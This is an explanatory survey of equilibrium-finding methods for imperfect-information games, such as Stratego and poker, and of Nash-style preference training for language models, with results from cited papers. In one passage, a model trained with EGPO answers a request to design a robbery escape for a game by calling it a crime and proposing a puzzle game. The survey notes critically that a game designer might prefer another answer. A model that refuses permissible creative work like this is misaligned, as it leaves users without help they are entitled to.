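In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a player loses nothing by always making the best move. In games with hidden information, good play usually has to be unpredictable. In a small version of poker, for example, both players put one unit in the pot, and the first player gets a winning or a losing card with equal chance. Only the first player sees the card. The first player always bets another unit with the winning card, and either gives up or bluffs with the same bet with the losing card. If the first player bets, the second player either calls by matching the bet or folds.

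The first player gains by bluffing if the second calls less than two thirds of the time, and the second gains by calling if the first bluffs with more than a third of losing cards. If two independent learners start out with few calls, the first learns to bluff often, and the second responds by calling often. The first then bluffs rarely, and the second goes back to calling rarely. The players circle the equilibrium, as in matching pennies. If the second player could see the first player's card, it would call only the bluffs, and neither player would need to randomise.

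*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) describes two ways naive self-play fails. Learners that always pick the move with the highest estimated value cannot randomise. Policy-gradient methods can, because they train a policy, a network that gives each move a probability, to favour moves that led to better results than expected. In self-play, however, they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

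### Averaging in sequential games

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, runs regret matching separately at each information state, which is everything a player has seen so far. Its guarantee covers the average strategy, which is equivalent to drawing one past policy at random at the start of each game and playing it throughout. In a game of many moves, this differs from averaging the move probabilities at each information state. Suppose one past policy always enters a certain position and attacks there, while another never enters it but would defend. A player who draws one of the two at the start of each game always attacks on reaching the position, whereas averaging the probabilities there gives an even mix of attack and defence.

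The average must therefore weight each policy by how often it reaches the position. Storing every past network gives the exact answer but uses a lot of memory. Neural versions of CFR instead train another network to imitate past play, which adds errors. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of fast game simulators with benchmarks, tested one such method, Deep CFR. The method nearly solved the tiny Kuhn poker in 100 iterations but struggled on Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states.

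### Regularised Nash dynamics

If the policy itself converges, there is no need to average it over training. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) makes the policy converge by penalising each player for departing from a reference policy and moving the reference from time to time. Perolat et al. (2021) published the theory. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes the method as three repeated steps.

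The first step changes the rewards. If player i plays move a with probability πᵢ(a), and the reference plays it with probability ρᵢ(a), the new reward is

(old reward) − η ln(πᵢ(a)/ρᵢ(a)) + η ln(πⱼ(b)/ρⱼ(b)),

where b is the opponent's move. Each player pays for playing a move more often than its reference does and receives the opponent's payment, so the game stays zero-sum. On average, a player pays η times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference.

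In the second step, the players learn in the modified game by replicator dynamics. Each move's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the move's advantage over the player's average reward. This is multiplicative weights with infinitely small steps. Let H be the KL divergence from the modified game's equilibrium π* to the current policies π, summed over players. The original payoffs contribute nothing to the change in H, because in a zero-sum game their effects on the two players cancel. The penalties contribute

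−η(KL(π*, π) + KL(π, π*)),

so H falls at least as fast as e^(−ηt). Without the penalty, H would stay constant and the players would cycle.

In the third step, the equilibrium just found becomes the new reference. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. They set η = 0.2 and start both players from a reference strategy that plays heads 99.9 per cent of the time. They report the first equilibrium, and solving the same equations again gives the next two.

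| Reference | Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads | Gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| After one round | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| After two | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.28 |
| After three | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.05 |

The outer loop is the proximal point method with KL divergence in place of squared distance. A larger η makes each inner game easier to solve but moves the reference less per round.

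### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em. DeepNash, a program by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, learned to arrange and play its pieces from scratch, without searching ahead. It trained for 7.21 million learning steps on batches of 768 games, again with η = 0.2.

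DeepNash won at least 97.1 per cent of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. On the Gravon website, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people in April 2022 and placed third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, give two reasons to discount the Gravon result in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Most strong players had left the site by then, and the opponents did not know they were playing a fixed program whose weaknesses they could exploit again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

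The convergence theorem does not cover DeepNash as built, because it assumes continuous time and exact values. DeepNash takes finite steps with a neural network and estimates values from sampled games. It changes the reference policy after a fixed number of steps, between 10,000 and 100,000, whether or not learning in the inner game has converged. It also blends the old reference policy into the new one.

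DeepNash also needed corrections that have no counterpart in the theory. Its network gives every legal move some probability, so it occasionally blunders. At a blunder rate of 0.1 per cent per move, for example, the chance of at least one blunder in 500 moves is 39 per cent, and a patient opponent can wait for it. Late in training, DeepNash therefore drops moves with a probability below 3 per cent and rounds the remaining probabilities to a fixed number of levels. Further rules remove obvious mistakes during play. Perolat and colleagues describe the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but their evidence consists of win rates because finding the best strategy against DeepNash is intractable in Stratego.

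### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD solves a modified game before it moves the reference. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, puts the pull into each update instead. The next policy π maximises

π·q − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where q holds the values of the moves, π_t is the current policy and ρ is a reference policy called the magnet. The first penalty pulls towards the magnet, and the second limits the size of the step. The solution is

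π(a) ∝ (π_t(a) ρ(a)^(αη) e^(ηq(a)))^(1/(1+αη)).

With a uniform magnet, magnetic mirror descent converges to a regularised equilibrium and gradually forgets old values, like the tabular method of Cen and colleagues but without a trial step. In matrix games, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + αη) per step, provided η ≤ α/L², so a small α permits only a tiny step. With payoffs up to 1 and α = 0.01, the bound halves every 6,932 steps, while the bound of Cen and colleagues halves every 139 rounds of two gradients each. With α = 0.1, the figures are 70 steps and about 14 rounds. By these bounds, the method of Cen and colleagues needs far fewer gradients in total, even though it uses two per round.

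The link to anchoring is clearest when MMD measures distance by squared length. With β = αη/(1 + αη), one step from z with magnet ζ is

z⁺ = βζ + (1 − β)(z − ηF(z)).

Sohrabi and colleagues' simplified method for noisy gradients has almost the same form. Its magnet is the starting point, its β decays over time, and it evaluates the gradient after the pull rather than before. With a constant pull, MMD ends at the regularised equilibrium. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, Sokota and colleagues either reduce α over time or let the magnet trail behind the current policy.

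Both versions matched or beat CFR on games small enough for the program to store every probability, although CFR⁺, which uses regret matching⁺, did best. On Leduc, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while a method from the 2021 theory paper had needed 200,000. The convergence proof does not cover these versions, because they apply the update separately at each information state.

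Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on two board games with hidden moves, 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. MMD was much harder to exploit than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common policy-gradient method. But they tuned MMD's step size and regularisation and left PPO at its default settings.

### Extragradient and optimism in sequential games

Cen and colleagues extended their two-gradient method to Markov games, in which both players' moves affect the next state as well as the current reward. At each state, the current estimates of future reward define a matrix game. The method solves this game approximately with the predictive update and records its value. Each pass does this for every state. If future rewards are discounted by 0.99 per step, each pass multiplies the error in the values by about 0.99, so halving the error takes 69 passes. The method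 needs a table of all states.

Games such as poker need a change of variables first. Each player's vector lists, for every sequence of that player's moves, the product of the probabilities of the individual moves. The expected payoff is then bilinear and the allowed vectors form a region with flat sides, so the projected optimistic method converges at the linear rate it has on such regions. Lazarsfeld and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Chung-Wei Lee and coauthors with extending the linear rate of optimistic multiplicative weights to these games.

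Optimism also improves CFR, especially plain CFR. Rudolph and colleagues ran several versions for 512 iterations and measured their exploitability, defined as half the duality gap.

| Exploitability | CFR | CFR with prediction | CFR⁺ | CFR⁺ with prediction | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0296 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0108 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
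| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0162 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

In three games, predicting the next losses cuts plain CFR's exploitability by a factor of 9 to 25. In CFR⁺, which resets negative regret totals to zero, prediction halves exploitability in one game and makes little difference in the other two. Discounted CFR, which gives old regrets less weight, has even lower exploitability in two of the three games.

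There is less direct evidence with neural networks. Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) added extragradient and lookahead averaging to MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent's policy learns from a critic that sees all the agents. They reported better convergence on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies and better teamwork in a simulated predator-prey chase. These tasks are far smaller than Stratego. Neither DeepNash nor the program that later surpassed it takes a trial step.

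### Exploitability at scale

Until recently, most papers measured neural policies either by exploitability in toy games such as Leduc or by matches between programs in large games. Matches can mislead, since program A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information states, in under two minutes per policy.

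They compared seven methods. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD. The others were R-NaD; NFSP, which trains against an average of its past policies; PSRO, which builds a growing population of opponents; and ESCHER, a neural form of CFR. For every game and method, they tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

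The generic methods did best, with roughly equal results. R-NaD and NFSP came close in some cases, PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every case. PPO had probably looked weak before because its entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play, was set too low. The best average results came with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01.

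Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the question settled, because four of the five games are alike, they tested only one version of each specialised method, and all methods seemed to be still improving at 10 million steps. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that such benchmarks demand little exploration, and provides harder games. In these, a policy-gradient method that pulls the policy towards its own moving average reached low exploitability, but only when training also started from positions partway through the game. Those starts can bias the equilibrium the players learn, and the paper proposes a correction.

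### Ataraxos

The strongest evidence for simple methods comes from Stratego. Ataraxos, a program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos also needed only about 160 million training games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

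Its training uses a policy gradient with two controls. One sets the size of each update, and the other pulls the policy towards a fixed, nearly uniform reference. Both the updates and the pull start large and then shrink. This schedule is closer to anchoring than to R-NaD, because the pull weakens while the reference stays fixed. When the pull weakened too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became predictable and it stopped learning. When the pull weakened too slowly, the program remained weak.

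During a game, Ataraxos uses a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move many times and makes one MMD update to its policy for the current move. Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of this search contributes. A difference of 100 Elo points means that the stronger side scores about 64 per cent.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
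| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference | 2174 |
| Search without the pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |
| Search with guesses that ignore how the opponent plays | 2148 |

The pull towards the trained policy matters most. Without it, the search exploits quirks of its simulated opponent that real opponents do not have. The effect of the pull towards the reference is within measurement error.

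### Special solvers or tuned policy gradients

Simple methods also worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's recent weights consistently played better than the latest weights. In Ataraxos, such an average was as good or better and varied less between runs. The policies people deploy are therefore often not exactly last iterates.

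Specialized solvers still do better when the game fits in memory. On Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex, Rudolph and colleagues measured approximate exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20 for neural MMD, more than a hundred times those of the best CFR variants. Texas hold'em has few enough possible hands that search methods can track the probability of each one. Sokota and colleagues note that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

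The specialised methods also have stronger theoretical support. CFR's guarantee requires weighting the value of a move by how likely the opponent and chance are to bring play to that position, whereas policy gradients use the ordinary expected result from the position. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient can approach a regularised equilibrium in such games, but only for its best iterate.

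The ranking of neural methods depends on the game. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trained opponents to exploit each finished policy, which gives a lower bound on the gap. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the bound was 0.36 for R-NaD and 0.73 for MMD. In a small version of Battleship, it was 1.16 for R-NaD and 1.02 for MMD, a difference within the spread between runs. MMD used the same settings in every game, so its larger bound in Goofspiel could be due to tuning. It could also be because MMD is pulled towards a fixed magnet and so settles at a regularised equilibrium, while R-NaD's reference keeps moving.

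Tuned policy gradient methods can still be improved. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which replaces the usual way of estimating how much better a move is than the policy's average. On three games of the same size as Rudolph and colleagues' benchmarks, VRPO had over 15 per cent lower exploitability than tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD, and used about 5 per cent more computation.

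## Training language models on human preferences

To teach a chatbot which answers people like, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they turn these choices into a score for every answer and train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. This is ordinary maximisation with no opponent, so there is no equilibrium for training to cycle around. The problem becomes a game when no set of scores fits the choices.

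### Scores and circular preferences

The usual scoring rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Each answer y has a reward r(y), and a person prefers y to y' with probability

1/(1 + e^(r(y') − r(y))).

An answer one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88 per cent. Developers fit a network, the reward model, to the recorded choices. They then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

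Rewards put all answers in a single order, but a population's preferences may not fit one. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 30 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 70 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses an example of this kind to show that the outcome of RLHF can depend on which pairs people compared. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards rank A highest. If the comparison of A with B is the missing one, B ranks highest, and if the comparison of B with C is missing, C does.

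### The preference game

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed dropping the rewards and treating the choices as a game, which they called Nash learning from human feedback. Each of two players chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to every answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that its answer wins the comparison. The players' positions are identical, so one policy can serve as the equilibrium strategy for both, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

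In the example, a model at the equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and wins half its comparisons against each answer. A model that always gives A loses to C 60 per cent of the time.

In practice both players also pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, so training aims at a regularised equilibrium π* with

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y against π* / β).

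With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the probabilities in the example become 0.427, 0.267 and 0.306. Because of the penalty, an opponent who always gives A beats this policy 52.3 per cent of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues object that an equilibrium policy is usually random, while users may want consistent answers. They propose a game in which a leader gives an answer and a follower sees it and tries to improve on it. The leader then has no reason to randomise, and in the example it always gives A, the answer whose worst loss is smallest. On a model with half a billion weights, their leader tied with a Nash method. The follower's revised answers beat that method in 59 per cent of comparisons, but they require generating a second answer.

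Serving the average policy would mean keeping every past version of the language model, so most recent work is on methods whose last iterate converges.

### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt the two-step method of Cen and colleagues to this game. Write the policy in terms of logits θ, one number per answer, so that π(y) is proportional to e^θ(y). Let w(μ) be the list of every answer's win rate against an opponent μ. One update is

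θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηw(μ).

The logits move towards those of the reference model and rise for answers that beat the opponent. EGPO applies this formula twice, first in a trial step with the current model as the opponent, then in a real step that starts again from the original θ with the trial model as the opponent. Because the game is symmetric, only one model needs training.

With exact win rates, each update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. Zhou and colleagues prove this for η up to 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the largest such step halves the bound every 49 updates. For a language model the limit on η is extremely small, since answers of 64 tokens with ten choices for each token give n = 10⁶⁴. The dependence on n is probably an artefact of the proof, because the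 theorem of Cen and colleagues for exact updates allows steps that do not shrink as n grows.

If the win rates contain noise with variance σ², the bound gains a constant term,

4σ² ln(3n)/β,

and the linear rate stays the same. With 100 answers, β = 0.1 and 100 comparisons to estimate each win rate, this term can be as large as 0.57, while the starting divergence from a uniform policy is at most 4.6. With a single comparison per win rate it can reach 57, which makes the bound useless. Smaller steps do not lower the term, although they average the noise over more updates, so the true error is probably smaller.

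For the game without a penalty, Zhou and colleagues choose β in proportion to the target gap ε, as Cen and colleagues did. The last iterate then reaches that gap in on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors.

### An update without an inner optimisation

Nobody can list the logits of every possible text, so the update has to become a loss for a network. Zhou and colleagues start from identity preference optimisation (IPO), an existing loss for comparison data. They draw two answers y and y' uniformly and a third answer y'' from the opponent, and ask a judge whether y and y' each beat y''. The loss is

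(ln[π(y)π_ref(y') / (π(y')π_ref(y))] − (I − I')/β)²,

where I is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and I' is the same for y'. Suppose y beats the opponent 55 per cent of the time and y' 45 per cent. With β = 0.1, the average target is then 1, so the loss pushes the model to raise the odds of y over y' to e, about 2.7, times their value in the reference model.

A gradient step of the right size on this loss equals the EGPO update, except for a constant added to every logit, which does not change the probabilities. Most earlier Nash methods define the next model as the minimiser of a loss and approximate it with a few gradient steps, so errors can build up from round to round. EGPO replaces this inner optimisation with two ordinary gradient steps.

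The match is exact only if every answer has its own logit. In a language model the answers share weights, and the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales the gradients. Uniformly drawn texts would be mostly gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues drew y and y' from the current model, choosing each token from the ten most likely with flattened probabilities.

### The test on a small model

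The language-model experiment used gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion weights. One copy, trained on public preference data, acted as the judge. Another, trained on a set of instructions and answers, was both the reference and the starting point. Zhou and colleagues trained six methods for ten epochs each on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts about safety. They measured win rates on 1,000 pairs of answers to 100 test prompts.

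EGPO beat the reference in 77.4 per cent of comparisons at its best epoch, while plain mirror descent, which uses only the trial step, reached 72.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then compared the models from each method's two best epochs directly. EGPO's models won 56 to 58 per cent of comparisons with mirror descent's models and 51 to 53 per cent with those of magnetic preference optimization (MPO), a language-model version of magnetic mirror descent.

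EGPO's lead over MPO at their best epochs is close to a tie. The standard error would be about 1.6 points even if the 1,000 comparisons were independent, and each method was trained only once. Choosing the best epochs also departs from the theory, which is about the last iterate. At epoch ten, EGPO's win rate over the reference was 75.2 per cent and MPO's was 66.3 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods over equal numbers of epochs, but EGPO uses two iterations for each policy update, so the methods may not have used equal numbers of gradients or judge calls. This probably does not explain EGPO's lead over mirror descent, because EGPO had reached 74.4 per cent after three epochs, a level mirror descent did not reach in ten.

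It is less clear that EGPO's lead comes from correcting rotation. After one epoch, when every model was still close to the reference, EGPO had already reached 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 for mirror descent. This looks more like faster movement than better stability. In simulated games with ten answers, Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO's advantage was greatest at β = 0.01 and that mirror descent did about as well when β was larger. The language models were trained with β = 0.1.

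A calculation on the three-answer example shows why β matters. Take η = 2 and measure how many updates each method needs to halve a small error near the regularised equilibrium:

| Penalty β | Mirror descent | EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 184 | 19 |

When β is 0.1, the penalty alone damps the rotation, so EGPO's extra trial step adds more computation than it saves. When β is 0.01, the trial step saves about five times as much computation as it adds.

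Zhou and colleagues treat the judge's choices as the true preferences, so the win rates show that EGPO is good at producing answers this judge prefers, but not that people would prefer them too. One test prompt was about how to design the escape from a shop robbery in a game. EGPO's model replied that the game "would be considered as a crime" and suggested making a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues present such answers as safe and constructive, but a game designer might well prefer a different one.

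### Rival methods

Several other methods use the same update formula as EGPO with a different opponent. In mirror descent, the opponent is the current model, and in Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, it is a blend of the current model and the reference model. INPO turns mirror descent into a loss on pairs of answers, and ONPO is an optimistic form of mirror descent.

| Method | Rate in the regularised game | Steps to a gap of ε in the original game | Iterate | Win rate over the reference, best and last epoch |
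|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1/T | 1/ε² | Average | 72.8, 70.7 |
| Nash-MD | Linear, down to an error of order η/β | None given | Last | 72.9, 72.9 |
| INPO | 1/T, if the model stays near the reference | 1/ε², average only | Last | Not in this test |
| MPO | Linear | 1/ε² | Last | 71.9, 66.3 |
| ONPO | None given | 1/ε | Average | Not in this test |
| EGPO | Linear | 1/ε | Last | 77.4, 75.2 |
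| Optimistic multiplicative weights | No penalty | log(1/ε), after a first phase | Last | Not in this test |

Zhou and colleagues left out INPO because it differs little from mirror descent, and ONPO because it does not target the regularised game. A policy-gradient version of Nash-MD did much worse than the version in the table, reaching 55.2 per cent at its best epoch.

The last row comes from *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The paper removes the penalty, and with it the bias towards the reference, and still proves a linear rate for the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights. Earlier proofs needed a unique equilibrium, but this one needs only that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. ε now stands for the smallest of these probabilities, which is 0.2 in the three-answer example.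 In that example, the term that grows fastest as ε shrinks in the bound on the first phase falls from about 3.5 billion to 16,000.

The condition is hard to meet in open-ended writing. If the example included a fourth answer that everyone ranked last, that answer would lose to each of the other three, so no equilibrium would use it and the theorem would no longer apply. Most texts a language model could produce are like this fourth answer.

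Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, point out that the convergence rates of earlier methods, including the mirror-prox method of Tiapkin and colleagues (2025), usually depend on the overall strength of the preferences. They prove a rate for mirror descent that depends only on the part of the preferences that rewards cannot express. The proof needs a step size based on the strength of that part, and this strength is hard to compute for a large set of answers.

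### Exploration

All of these guarantees assume that the learner can find out how every answer fares, but a real system learns only about answers that some model has produced. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/β. The reference model rarely produces the informative answers, and INPO's own updates do not make them appear sooner. With β = 0.01, INPO still has a large gap after 1.8 billion samples with probability at least 90 per cent, but with β = 0.1 the bound rules nothing out.

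The ENPO method adds a second policy to explore new answers. In each round, this policy samples answers on which the current model could differ most from some alternative, relative to what the data so far can rule out. Another loss term keeps the new model close to the previous one. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but its guarantee is for a mixture of the iterates or for the best one.

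DENPO, a simplified version, uses rough substitutes for the search. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, on 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and repeated each run three times. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers. The model scored 34.8 per cent before this training.

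| Step size relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 |
| 4 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 |
| 8 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

DENPO's gain over INPO comes from tolerating larger steps, and the two methods are about equal at the default step. INPO's default run improved the model by 19 points with β = 0.0025, even though the exponential bound is extremely large at that value, so the worst case does not describe this run. The experiment also does not test whether Nash methods cope with circular preferences, because the judge during training was a reward model, which gives each answer a single score.

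### Uncertain preferences

A policy can be an equilibrium for the measured preferences and still do badly if those measurements are slightly off. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of games in which a majority prefers the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. One of these majorities is only 51.5 to 54 per cent, so a small measurement error can reverse it.

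Robust training adds an adversary that may change the preferences within a fixed budget, and a fourth variable that enforces the budget. An optimistic mirror method updates all four variables together. In these games, robust training closed 96 per cent of the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case shortfall when the training and test budgets matched. When the error was smaller than training had allowed for, the robust policy could do worse than the ordinary one. The convergence theorem covers the average iterate of a simplified game with a fixed list of answers, not the language-model version.

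For that version, Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to summarise online posts. Three language models not used in the training then compared its summaries with those from Nash-MD's policy-gradient version. Across the three evaluating models and two training budgets, the robust model won 58 to 73 per cent of comparisons in five of the six cases and 49 per cent in the sixth.

### Averaging at the moment of use

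Averaging the iterates is practical when the players choose from a short list. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) leave the language model unchanged, draw 64 answers to a prompt, compare every pair and compute an equilibrium over the answers. One of their two algorithms is an optimistic mirror method that outputs the average iterate, which takes only 64 numbers to store.

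On a summarisation task this raised the win rate, counting a draw as half a win, from 62.9 to about 73 per cent. That matched a model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on comparison data under the Bradley–Terry model. But comparing 64 answers in pairs takes 2,016 judge calls per prompt, whereas a reward model needs 64. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that errors in the judge can do more damage than errors in a reward model. With a judge, the worst-case gap is proportional to how poorly the original model covers the possible answers, while with a reward model it grows only as the square root of a similar quantity.

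### The case for reward models

If preferences are close to transitive, treating training as a game adds little to RLHF. Koriyama and Liang prove that the first step of a Nash method is then nearly the same as RLHF with each answer's average advantage over the reference model's answers as its reward. The circular part of the preferences contributes a small correction at the second step, and later steps change almost nothing.

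Measured preferences can be close to this case. Ahmed and colleagues found that a judge trained on pairs of answers gave circular preferences in 1.4 per cent of the triples they checked. The best Bradley–Terry fit differed from the judge's win rates by 3.1 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues see non-transitive behaviour in their results because MPO beat Nash-MD head to head but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference. MPO beat both opponents, so these results are not circular. Averaging over prompts can produce the same pattern even when rewards perfectly explain the choices on each prompt.

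Reward-based training also has a track record in deployed products. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which extends the game to many players, names InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as systems built with Bradley–Terry pipelines. The Nash experiments described here, by contrast, are research runs on models with between half a billion and about eight billion weights.

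Pásztor and colleagues compared the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD with RLOO, a reward-based method, on a model with half a billion weights. After a search over settings for both methods, Nash-MD won 61 per cent of the comparisons. The judge was the same kind of pairwise preference model that Nash-MD trains on, which gives Nash-MD an advantage over a method that maximises a separate score for each response. Nash-MD beat its starting model 72 per cent of the time in this study but only 55 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' test. The tasks and models differed, but a gap that large suggests that settings and implementation can matter as much as the choice between a game and a reward.
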